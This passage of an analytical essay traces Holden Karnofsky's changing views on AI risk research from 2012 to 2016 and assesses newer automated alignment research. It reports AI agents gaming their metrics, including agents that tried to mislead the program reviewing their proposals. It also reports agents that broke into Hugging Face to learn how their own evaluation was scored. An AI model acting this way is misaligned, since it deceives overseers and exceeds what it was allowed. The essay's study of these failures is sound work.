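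Users and developers had good reasons to want software that acts without asking. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2012 that most software already does, as when a car's stability control brakes a wheel. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that if a person who checks each trade accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the program can make the whole system more than twice as fast. Gwern also cited "advanced chess", in which people and programs played as teams. At first a good player added a lot to a program, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of their human member's mistakes. Karnofsky was right that such teams would come before machines that need no help, but in chess their advantage was short-lived.

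*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes what may be a subtler pressure toward agents. It considers an AI that has to find the best plan its owner has the resources for. The owner's most capable resource is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out.

The failure of the tool prediction does not refute the obsolescence objection, because Karnofsky relied on that prediction only in the case where AGI arrived suddenly. But it does make the Institute's old question of what a program is trying to achieve harder to dismiss. Nobody has to ask that about a program that only displays a route, but people do have to ask it about one that works alone for hours with access to their files.

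### How far "useful" and "safe" merged

Karnofsky's suggestion that friendliness would come with intelligence has held up better than his prediction about tools. MIRI's Nate Soares used to illustrate the danger of a badly specified goal with the sorcerer's apprentice, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, because adding water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron and stop if asked. Language models learn what people usually mean from the text they train on, and developers then train them further on examples of good answers. A model that took every request literally would be a bad product, so companies had a commercial reason to fix this.

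The merger is only partial. A model that is very useful to its owner is also useful to an owner who wants to build a bomb, and as another commenter noted, it took additional training to make chatbots refuse such requests. A system can also look good to the people who judge it without being good for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that a model in public use could plausibly show, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy, where a model gives in to the user's mistaken belief, and reward hacking, where a program exploits a flaw in how people measure its success.

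That list is evidence against Karnofsky's 90%. Whether an AI's goals match what people want is one of the main questions in safety research in 2026, so the distinction is still relevant. He and Amodei were closer to the truth about the Institute's version of it. In 2012 its staff spoke of friendliness mainly as a property of a "utility function", a formula for scoring outcomes, whose score an AI would maximise. Developers of language models don't write such a formula, and much of the theory about how to write one is of no obvious use to them. Karnofsky's forecast was about the period when AGI arrives, so it could still come true, but it would be odd for the question to stop mattering just as the systems became more powerful.

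### AI that does safety research

Karnofsky's central claim was that AI tools would make people much better at safety research before AGI arrived. This has started to happen. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment on training a capable model using only a much weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the capable model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

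The new method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), but brought no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models. Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the capable model choose that answer. Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single score to optimize, and warned that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

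Chen and colleagues went further with Claude Opus 4.8, assigning five agents to each of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models and shared the results. They improved the models' behaviour in all ten cases, and the improvement held on tests the agents had not seen. The team also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. People submitted ideas for seven of the ten cases, and in all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, whose result was the best of about 150 attempts, while each person had one. It is more telling that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

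In a smaller test, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So an AI can already do a useful part of the work of making a stronger AI behave, at least for problems people know how to measure.

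These agents still depended on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single approach published in 2023. When the researchers removed the literature review, the score in that case fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once. The other main methods the agents borrowed also came from recent experiments on language models. This fits Karnofsky's view that research is more useful when researchers can see the systems they are studying, but not his idea that better tools would make earlier research pointless, because the tools needed earlier research to build on.

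People also still decide what to measure, and an agent can't improve its score on a danger that nobody has thought of a test for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that human researchers remained pivotal when AI agents created new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks. Anthropic likewise expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good tests of them.

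A tool that redoes the earlier work must also be trustworthy. Chen's team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Karnofsky's tool would have had no reason to trick anybody, but these agents did, because they were trying to raise a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, examines a plan in which people and AIs of each generation work out how to make the next generation safe. The plan works only if the first AI in the series is not secretly working against its makers. Research on how to check an AI's work is therefore hard to leave to the AI, and better tools are least likely to make this kind of early work obsolete.

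It is not yet clear whether the tools will arrive early enough. The companies that use them for safety research also use them to build more capable AI, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace "as AI begins to build itself". Chen and colleagues worry that safety research may not keep pace, because researchers can quickly tell whether a model has become more capable, while its worst misbehaviour may appear only after the model has worked on its own for days. In 2011 Karnofsky imagined tools that would help people prepare for AGI, but said much less about the possibility that the same tools would leave them less time to prepare.

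## Whether work without tests could succeed

Karnofsky expected friendliness theory to fail even if no better tools had arrived by the time somebody built an AGI, because its developers would have had no way to test it first. He believed that people mostly get difficult things right through feedback loops. His 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, describes these as trying something, seeing how it goes, making small adjustments and trying again many times.

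According to the feedback objection, complicated plans usually fail unless people can correct them by trial. Nobody can try out a safety theory for a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, so a theory written in advance will probably fail, even if its authors are very clever and have chosen the right problem.

### One attempt

Karnofsky made this the first objection of his 2012 critique. He asked readers to imagine that the Singularity Institute had built an AGI and written a formal argument that the AGI's goal was good for people. In this scenario, 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument before the institute switched the AGI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even though he was assuming that the theory was finished and relevant.

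He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he could see several ways for things to go wrong. The programmers might write down their values incorrectly, or write them down correctly and discover that those values had terrible consequences. Or the goal might be fine but the AGI might have a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody would notice until the AGI had changed a great deal in the world. By the Institute's own arguments, even a small error in any of these would probably be catastrophic.

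Karnofsky illustrated the worry with a Less Wrong comment by the cryptographer Wei Dai. Cryptographers often prove that a code is secure, and then somebody finds a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure" it used. For example, a proof might show that nobody can work out the key from the encrypted messages, but an attacker might still work it out from how long the computer takes to encrypt them. Dai wrote that such mistakes were still happening after decades of research. He expected that proving an AGI friendly would be much harder, and that researchers would not have decades to improve the proofs.

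The comparison supports Karnofsky on one point, since cryptographers learn of their mistakes from people who attack their codes, and friendliness theory had no attackers. But cryptographers still use proofs, because even a proof with an imperfect definition rules out many attacks and shows the next researcher which assumption to examine.

The 90% figure is a good reason not to switch the machine on, but a weaker reason not to do the research. If an AGI built without any theory would end in disaster 99 times out of 100, a theory that failed 90% of the time would raise the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 10%. Karnofsky replied that the Institute was encouraging people to build agents when tools would be safer, so its work would increase the risk if it had any effect. This reply became much weaker once he lost confidence in the tool idea, leaving him with the milder claim that theory could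 help only a little.

Tallinn agreed that there might be no second attempt. He told Karnofsky in the 2011 call, which they later published, that a very sudden jump to powerful AI was dangerous because nobody could correct or reverse it. He took this as a reason to start work, and Karnofsky took it as a reason to expect the work to fail. They could both have been right, since work can be worth doing even if it will probably fail.

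People sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded successfully on its first attempt in space, in January 2022, but engineers had spent years unfolding its parts on the ground and repairing what tore. Friendliness theorists in 2012 could not run similar tests, because no existing program was much like the machine they were writing about.

### Testing the people instead

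Karnofsky could not test the theory, so he looked for a way to test the team. He suggested that the staff sell speech-recognition or translation software. He thought anyone with rare insights into AI should be able to turn some of them into products, and that doing so would hold the team accountable to something other than its own intuitions. Tallinn answered that he cared about the final result. He returned to his comparison with a terminal disease and said nobody should require a cure to be useful in some other area as well. He thought making products to sell was a sensible tactic for a commercial start-up, and that the world needed several kinds of research teams.

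Tallinn was right that safety work needn't produce anything to sell, but an outsider who can't judge the work may still want to know whether the people doing it have succeeded at anything before. In their interview with Karnofsky, the Institute's staff agreed that an outsider could reasonably wait for achievements, and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They also mentioned Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had started and that might have impressed people, but that he had abandoned when he decided it was the wrong problem. Neither the publications nor Flare could have tested the theory itself, because a team might write excellent software and still be wrong about how an AGI would behave.

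The staff's fear that useful inventions would bring unsafe AI closer looks more reasonable now than it did then, because Google's researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, one of the two areas Karnofsky had suggested as benign.

### Two sceptical effective altruists

Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, made the objection on behalf of ordinary donors. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* (2013), he agreed that the far future mattered most and that people could influence it, but wrote, "I just don't think we can do it in a reliable way".

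Wildeford took his evidence from charities whose results researchers had checked. An American programme that taught literacy to parents and children together sounded certain to work, but it had no effect. A widely repeated estimate held that treating people for parasitic worms bought a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell's staff found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43. If estimates could be this wrong about treatments already in use, Wildeford saw no reason to trust estimates about human extinction.

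He compared donating to such causes to buying a $2 lottery ticket with a $100 prize and no stated odds. Even if he knew the odds were between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, he wrote, he would not find the bet inviting. At those odds the ticket is worth between 67 cents and $10, and it is a good buy if the odds are better than 1 in 50. His reluctance makes sense only if the true odds are probably near the bottom of the range. His examples of inflated estimates are some evidence that they are, but they don't prove it for a completely different kind of work.

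Wildeford decided to give to GiveWell's top charities unless a donation elsewhere would teach him something about what works. After long arguments with readers, he came to think that all his donations should go towards finding out what works, and that charities learn more from their ordinary work than he had realised. He also regretted using the word "unproven", because he had meant work without tight feedback loops or experiments. He later ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group concerned with the risks of AI.

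MIRI's staff thought he had chosen the wrong comparison. They argued that people are bad at producing social change on purpose but have a good record of producing mathematics. When Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its formal foundations, he could check at each step whether his definitions had the properties he wanted. MIRI was trying to do something similar for other parts of good reasoning, so it did have feedback. This is a fair reply to the claim that its researchers couldn't know when they were wrong. But Kolmogorov already knew a great deal about dice, insurance and measurement errors, and could see whether his theory fitted them. MIRI's researchers could check whether a theorem followed from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions would be true of a future AI.

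The programmer Jeff Kaufman took up the question four years later, spending most of July 2017 talking to AI researchers and reading the arguments. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports his discussion with one of the sceptics, a computer scientist at Brown University. Littman worried that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested in the world. Kaufman summarised his view as "Since we can't tell if that's progress, it probably isn't". Littman knew that physicists successfully extrapolate to galaxies they will never visit, but he thought it a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity that behaves so predictably.

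A former enthusiast from the community around the Institute made a similar complaint in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, arguing that the community's members favoured thought experiments over real ones and inevitably made mistakes as a result.

Kaufman at first guessed that researchers disagreed about whether to work on AI risk because they disagreed about how far away AGI was, but in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) he wrote that this guess had been wrong. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) he concluded that he was not convinced either that AI risk should be a high priority or that it shouldn't, because well-qualified people held wildly different views and he did not know enough machine learning to choose between them. He was pessimistic about MIRI's approach, partly because his experience with academic papers had made him doubt that theory does much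 for engineering beyond tidying up what people already know. He was more hopeful about experiments that made current systems safer, though he thought that even this work would be somewhat more efficient later and that its main value for now was in building a field of researchers.

### Pascal's mugging

Some of the Institute's supporters thought none of these doubts mattered, because with so much at stake even a tiny chance of success was worth funding. Karnofsky called this argument Pascal's mugging, a term he took from Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he's lying, and a tiny probability multiplied by enough deaths seems to justify paying. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number, so anyone who reasons this way can be exploited by a liar who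 makes a large enough threat.

Karnofsky accepted that donors should aim for the most good on average. He objected to taking rough estimates literally, and returned to the point in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* in November 2011. In his view an estimate is only one piece of evidence, and a donor should combine it with what is already known about how much good a donation usually does. If both are bell curves, the combined figure is

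m + (X − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

where m is the usual amount of good, s is how much charities typically vary, X is the new estimate and e is its likely error. Suppose that charities usually do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and somebody claims that a new one does 1,000. If the claim could easily be wrong by 10 units, the combined figure is about 11. If it could easily be wrong by 1,000, the figure is 1.001, and the donor should more or less ignore the claim.

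Critics on Less Wrong replied that Karnofsky's result came mostly from his bell curve, which treats a charity 1,000 times better than usual as practically impossible from the start. Such projects do sometimes occur. The smallpox vaccine, the first vaccine of any kind, was about as unproven as a project can be, and it has saved hundreds of millions of lives. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, a donor should still discount a rough estimate, but by much less than Karnofsky's formula suggests.

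The Institute's leaders did not need to settle this because they rejected the argument too, and Karnofsky cited comments by Yudkowsky and Vassar as evidence. Their side did not think the odds were tiny. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and by 2016 Karnofsky had noticed that the main researchers at MIRI and Oxford generally tried to show that their key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

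This shows that they were not muggers, but it doesn't answer the feedback objection. They were mostly estimating the chance that AI would be dangerous, but a donor also needs to estimate the chance that a particular piece of work would help. If the danger is 10% and a theory has one chance in 1,000 of averting it, the donor is paying for one chance in 10,000. That may still be a good deal. People buy smoke alarms on worse odds because somebody has counted the fires. In 2012 nobody had anything to count that would show whether one in 1,000 was too high or too low.

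### Karnofsky's change of mind

When Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007, he thought people could hardly do any good without feedback loops. By 2016 he thought feedback loops were very helpful but not essential. Open Philanthropy published his reasons, which drew heavily on history. His staff had looked through 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many had gone roughly as the donors planned, with little trial and error. He also read about thinkers who had been right long before anyone could prove it. Jeremy Bentham, for example, argued from simple principles for abolishing slavery, for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts, when many people found these conclusions repugnant. Karnofsky also mentioned Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, as a place that had produced great value with very little competition or accountability.

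He looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subject. He found some, such as the chemist Linus Pauling with his faith in vitamin C, but fewer than he expected.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky's most useful source on science was Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, and such books rarely include people who reasoned carefully but turned out to be wrong. The Bell Labs example is about a different kind of feedback from the experiments Karnofsky found lacking in 2012. Its engineers may have had few competitors, but they could find out in an afternoon whether a new transistor amplified a signal. Karnofsky's reading of history is a reasonable answer to donors like Wildeford who wanted measured results before they gave, but it gives little evidence about whether 100 experts could get an AGI right on the first attempt.

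He kept part of his old view. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he thought that even the effective altruists who impressed him most gave too little attention to feedback.

The practical result was hits-based giving, which Open Philanthropy described in April 2016, a month before it made AI risk a priority. It compared the approach to that of businesses that depend on a few enormous successes, and was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still works this way, and cites as an example the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution.

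Hits-based giving relies on much higher probabilities than Pascal's mugging, though the two may sound alike. A donor who funds 30 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 96% chance of seeing at least one succeed, and can find out over the years whether 10% was about right. A donor can't check a one-in-a-billion estimate this way. AI safety fits the hits-based model only partly, because donors can see whether a grant produced a useful technique but can't count averted catastrophes.

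Karnofsky had also come to accept slow or informal feedback. A charity that cannot measure its effect on the world can still notice whether good people want to work for it and whether outsiders take it seriously. MIRI had such signs, and its mathematicians could check their proofs. But until AI systems had enough freedom to misbehave in interesting ways, MIRI could not get even slow or informal feedback on whether its ideas would make a real AI safer.

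### Something to experiment on

Safety researchers still write theory, but they no longer have to rely on it alone, because they can now experiment on language models. These models are general enough to mislead people, give in to them or cheat on a task, and researchers can change how a model is trained and see what happens. In 2026, Chen's team ran experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour that involved about 1,600 attempts, each of which was one pass through the loop that Karnofsky had described.

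Some of the earlier experimental work carried over to the new systems, contrary to what the sceptics had expected. In July 2017 Kaufman asked Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, about a new method for training a program on people's preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the behaviour they liked better, and the program learned from their choices. In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), Wiedenbeck called it good machine learning but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because the systems that led to AGI would look very different. A few years later AI companies were using versions of the same method to make chatbots helpful and polite. The researchers had already shown that it worked on simulated robots and video games before there were chatbots to train with it.

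Researchers now also get feedback from failures that nobody planned. In July 2026 around a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to find out how their own evaluation was scored. In October the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote about whether this counted as scheming. In 2012 she could have asked that question only about a hypothetical system. People can study and correct this sort of failure, but it was also a real attack on another company, and the first sign of trouble from a more capable system might be much worse.

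Nobody has had to do what Karnofsky feared and switch on an all-powerful machine with only a theory to suggest it was safe. Companies release a somewhat stronger model every few months and watch how it behaves. This helps as long as the stronger model goes wrong in roughly the same ways as the weaker one and people can still correct it. The first model that failed either condition would again be an untested case, and experience with earlier models might make people overconfident.

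Experiments also don't show whether the effort as a whole is making people safer. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes Karnofsky's example of a project to detect and stop an AI's scheming against its users. The method might excite people so much that they use it instead of another that would have worked. If it then fails, the project has done tremendous harm, even if its researchers had excellent feedback on the method throughout.

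## What the silence of AI experts showed

Karnofsky could not test friendliness theory and thought he knew too little about AI to judge it by reading, so he looked at how better-informed people had reacted. In February 2011, according to notes that GiveWell (2011) published, he told the Singularity Institute's staff that his own intuitions mattered little. He said that among the people who "ought to know better", the famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them.

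Much of the early scepticism relied on the assumption that if AI were so dangerous, and there were useful work to do about it, experts would say so. Since they didn't, sceptics inferred that they probably had strong reasons against the idea, even if they hadn't written them down. Most of us dismiss perpetual-motion machines in the same way, without finding the flaw in the drawing.

At least one AI expert had spoken up. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, who had told a conference in Oxford that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" Tallinn had also spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, and he took the lack of one as a sign that the arguments were good. Karnofsky had seen few knockdown answers either, but he thought this might be because the best-placed people were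 ignoring the Institute, and he took their lack of endorsements as a sign that the arguments were bad.

In 2012 Karnofsky also doubted the weight of the endorsements the Institute did have. Its supporters pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it seemed to him that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and that Kurzweil thought safety came from transparency and strong institutions. As far as he knew, neither had publicly endorsed friendliness theory.

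### When silence is evidence

Inferring from experts' silence that there is no problem takes for granted that some people have the relevant expertise, have examined the question, and would speak up if they found a problem.

Suppose you think a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If experts have studied it, they might stay silent 10% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, so their silence should cut your estimate to 10%. If they haven't studied it, they might stay silent 90% of the time when it is real and 95% of the time when it isn't, so your estimate should fall only to 49%.

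The lack of warnings from astronomers about an approaching asteroid is good evidence that no large one is coming. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014), written for GiveWell, reported that NASA had tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, and all of those as big as the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. None of the tracked asteroids was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. Some astronomers' job is to find asteroids, and any who found a dangerous one would have every reason to announce it.

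Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, gave an opposite example in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). Computer scientists had developed the Internet's basic protocols by the 1980s, but they didn't foresee its huge growth in the 1990s, or that most people would use computers mainly to communicate. Their silence about social networks in 1985 was no evidence that social networks would never matter, because knowing how to move data between machines told them little about what millions of people would do with the connection. Dietterich thought AI researchers might be in a similar position on safety. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who might not have been the best people to judge whether others would use it for speed records or bombers.

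### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned about AI risk. In 2012 he had assumed that they had a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to engage. He guessed that this counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical fields found the idea of a tool intuitive. But he had no evidence that AI researchers were unconcerned for that reason.

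He began to doubt this picture in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. In the longer account Open Philanthropy linked to, he recalled that his friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. This was second-hand evidence from a small circle, but it was his first evidence of why the experts were silent.

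GiveWell's investigation, which began in January 2014, collected better evidence. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, did have reasons for being unworried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that researchers had few incentives to develop an AI that threatened society. He worried more about computer viruses, since criminals clearly gain from improving them. His point about incentives answers stories about malicious inventors well, but it is a weaker reply to fears of an accident, which he could imagine in the very long run. He also thought it made sense for researchers to think about these questions "at least a little bit", and said there was little focused discussion of them.

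GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell's explanation for AI researchers' silence about the risks. He thought they associated the subject with science fiction and a fringe of their own field, and sometimes took talk of danger as an attack by people who feared technology. He also thought that considering distant risks would take time from their current projects, and that they lacked an obvious framework for studying those risks rigorously. Russell wanted more research, so he may have been too ready to explain away his colleagues' lack of interest. But if he was even partly right, a researcher's silence didn't necessarily mean they had a counterargument.

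AI experts had examined the question at least once, in 2008 and 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American AI society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Russell, its main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. One subgroup was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but still thought that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Dietterich, a member, found the meeting interesting but said it had produced few concrete results. The panel was the best evidence that the experts had thought-out reasons for their lack of concern, and even these experts wanted some research.

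In a June 2014 note to Berger's post, Karnofsky asked whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or whether people were doing nothing although action might well help. He guessed the second. Berger was more cautious. He would normally have deferred to most experts, but he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported the experts' lack of concern. He ranked AI below biosecurity and research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

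Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, found it clearer than the Institute's writings but similar in message, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book received a lot of favourable attention. Some came from public figures, which was weak evidence about AI. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), for example, quotes Bill Gates saying he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, which was stronger evidence.

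Karnofsky's friends in AI gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This was the most telling evidence, because if the points were new to those researchers, they could not have already considered and rejected them. Karnofsky also noticed that none of the AI researchers who criticised the book used his distinction between tools and agents.

GiveWell sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to the conference in Puerto Rico. Afterwards Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update" and took the open letter as fairly clear evidence that many experts saw real risks and useful research to do now. But LeCun and Etzioni also signed the letter, and both continued to argue against alarm. Karnofsky later wrote that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but that the letter and reports from the conference had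 refuted his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments.

In August 2015, Karnofsky's staff considered two interpretations of the signatures. If the signatories wanted research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, their signing without saying so suggested that they hadn't thought about it carefully, which was also a reason to prepare. The second inference goes too far. Experts' inattention makes their lack of concern less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

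Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could be called "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks were partly technical, partly social and not directly connected to any recognised near-term problem, so no branch of computer science naturally covered them. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

GiveWell made the risks of AI one of its priority causes in March 2015, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. Karnofsky worried that he might be too late, because whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too. His staff then studied the grant applications that had followed Musk's gift. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, they put significant time into a $1.2 million grant and began a trial with Daniel Dewey, whom they asked to map the field.

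### What he withdrew and what he kept

Karnofsky kept some of his 2012 views. Some of his claims were about machines that nobody had built, so nothing that happened by 2016 could confirm or refute them.

| Claim in 2012 | Position by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Experts are silent because they have strong counterarguments | Withdrawn |
| The distinction between tools and agents is probably their reason | Withdrawn |
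| A general AI will by default be a tool that people can inspect | Mostly withdrawn |
| The Institute is badly run | Softened, because MIRI had improved |
| A tiny chance of success is not enough to justify a donation | Kept |
| Later developments will make early work irrelevant | Kept as a substantial risk, no longer as the expected outcome |
| A goal that 100 experts had checked would still probably bring disaster | Never tested |
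| A powerful AI with bad goals might bargain with people instead of attacking them | Never tested |

He changed his mind about tools after learning more about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. Such a program learns to act from the start, and its training doesn't require a stage at which it lists its options and explains them to a person, so he thought an agent might be much easier and faster to build than a tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its decisions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

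The last claim in the table rests on a comparison with mosquitoes. People are much smarter than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it. Karnofsky could imagine people preferring an honest deal with them if one were possible. He had counted this among his minor doubts in 2012.

Besides relaxing his demand for feedback loops, Karnofsky grew more confident in effective altruists. He acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in this shift. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky thought he had needed new evidence to change his mind, and did not think he had been stubborn or illogical before. But he could have collected some of that evidence sooner by asking AI researchers in 2011 the questions that GiveWell asked in 2014.

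### Garfinkel's criticism

Karnofsky now gave less weight to the absence of endorsements and more to arguments that thoughtful effective altruists took seriously. This had its own risk, because those people might also be relying on each other's judgement.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, first made a case for "measured skepticism" in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018). Two years later he went through the arguments at length with Lempel, who had moved to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In that interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he said the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that now depended on them. Little had been written about catastrophic AI accidents besides Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and very few sceptical experts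 had set out their objections point by point.

Garfinkel's main objection concerned what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system jumps in a short time from doing little of interest to doing everything people can do. He put the chance of anything like this below 10%. As far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* didn't directly compare this scenario with a gradual expansion of what AI can do. The difference matters because in a gradual expansion people would probably see clumsy deceptions before skilful ones, and could learn from them by trial and error.

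He also distrusted the argument that because most possible goals would make a powerful AI dangerous, the AI people build will probably be dangerous. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he pointed out, but engineers don't choose designs at random. He saw no obvious reason why machines couldn't learn what people want if they can learn to recognise faces, which nobody can define precisely.

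He found some newer arguments more plausible, but they existed mostly as a few recent blog posts, and he would not have wanted to send millions of dollars and many careers into the field based on them alone. He favoured expanding the field anyway, because it was still neglected and there were plausible ways to help.

None of this revives the inference from expert silence, since Garfinkel agreed that few experts had examined the arguments, but it does weaken Karnofsky's next step. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that a simple, logical argument with surprising conclusions generally deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw. That is a good rule for choosing what to investigate, but an argument's survival means little if no capable person is trying to refute it. One response to the talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, said, "We have no good critics."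 Machine-learning sceptics such as Ng and LeCun thought the arguments were obviously wrong, and so not worth more of their time.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. He mentioned a 2018 post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano against the idea of a sudden takeoff, which seemed to have changed many minds in the community. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. If so, Tallinn's failure to find a rebuttal in the Bay Area had also been weak evidence, because someone could already have worked out a good one.

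Events since then have supported Garfinkel's view of the order in which problems appear. Researchers caught the agents that cheated in Anthropic's 2026 experiments, as he had expected would happen with early failures. But the agents did cheat, which supports Karnofsky's decision to fund safety research. Karnofsky's case for preparing did not depend on a sudden jump, since his staff had said they were highly uncertain about the speed of progress.

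Berger suggested in 2014 that donors could pay for a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers, and that it could be valuable even if it found that most AI researchers were right not to worry. Such an assessment might have turned up some of Garfinkel's objections before Open Philanthropy made its large bet in 2016.

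## Whether there was anything to research: the agendas of 2015 and 2016

Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that AI researchers lacked an obvious framework for studying distant risks rigorously. This may have been the most practical reason for their silence, because even professors who believed in the danger needed projects to give their students. Ng made a similar complaint in the 2015 Splinter interview in which he compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

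The no-directions objection keeps the end of that sentence and drops the rest. If there are no concrete problems to work on, a donor can only pay people to worry, however near human-level AI may be. To judge this, we need some idea of what a concrete problem is. A usable research direction seems to need three things:

- a problem, stated precisely enough that two people would agree on what counts as solving it
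- a method that researchers can try with the tools they already have
- a sign by which they would recognise progress along the way

By this test, "Does this drug make mice live longer?" is a research direction and "How can we cure ageing?" is not. Passing the test answers only the claim that there is nothing to do. It doesn't show that a project is worthwhile, since counting the bricks in the Bodleian Library would also pass.

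### The 2015 research priorities

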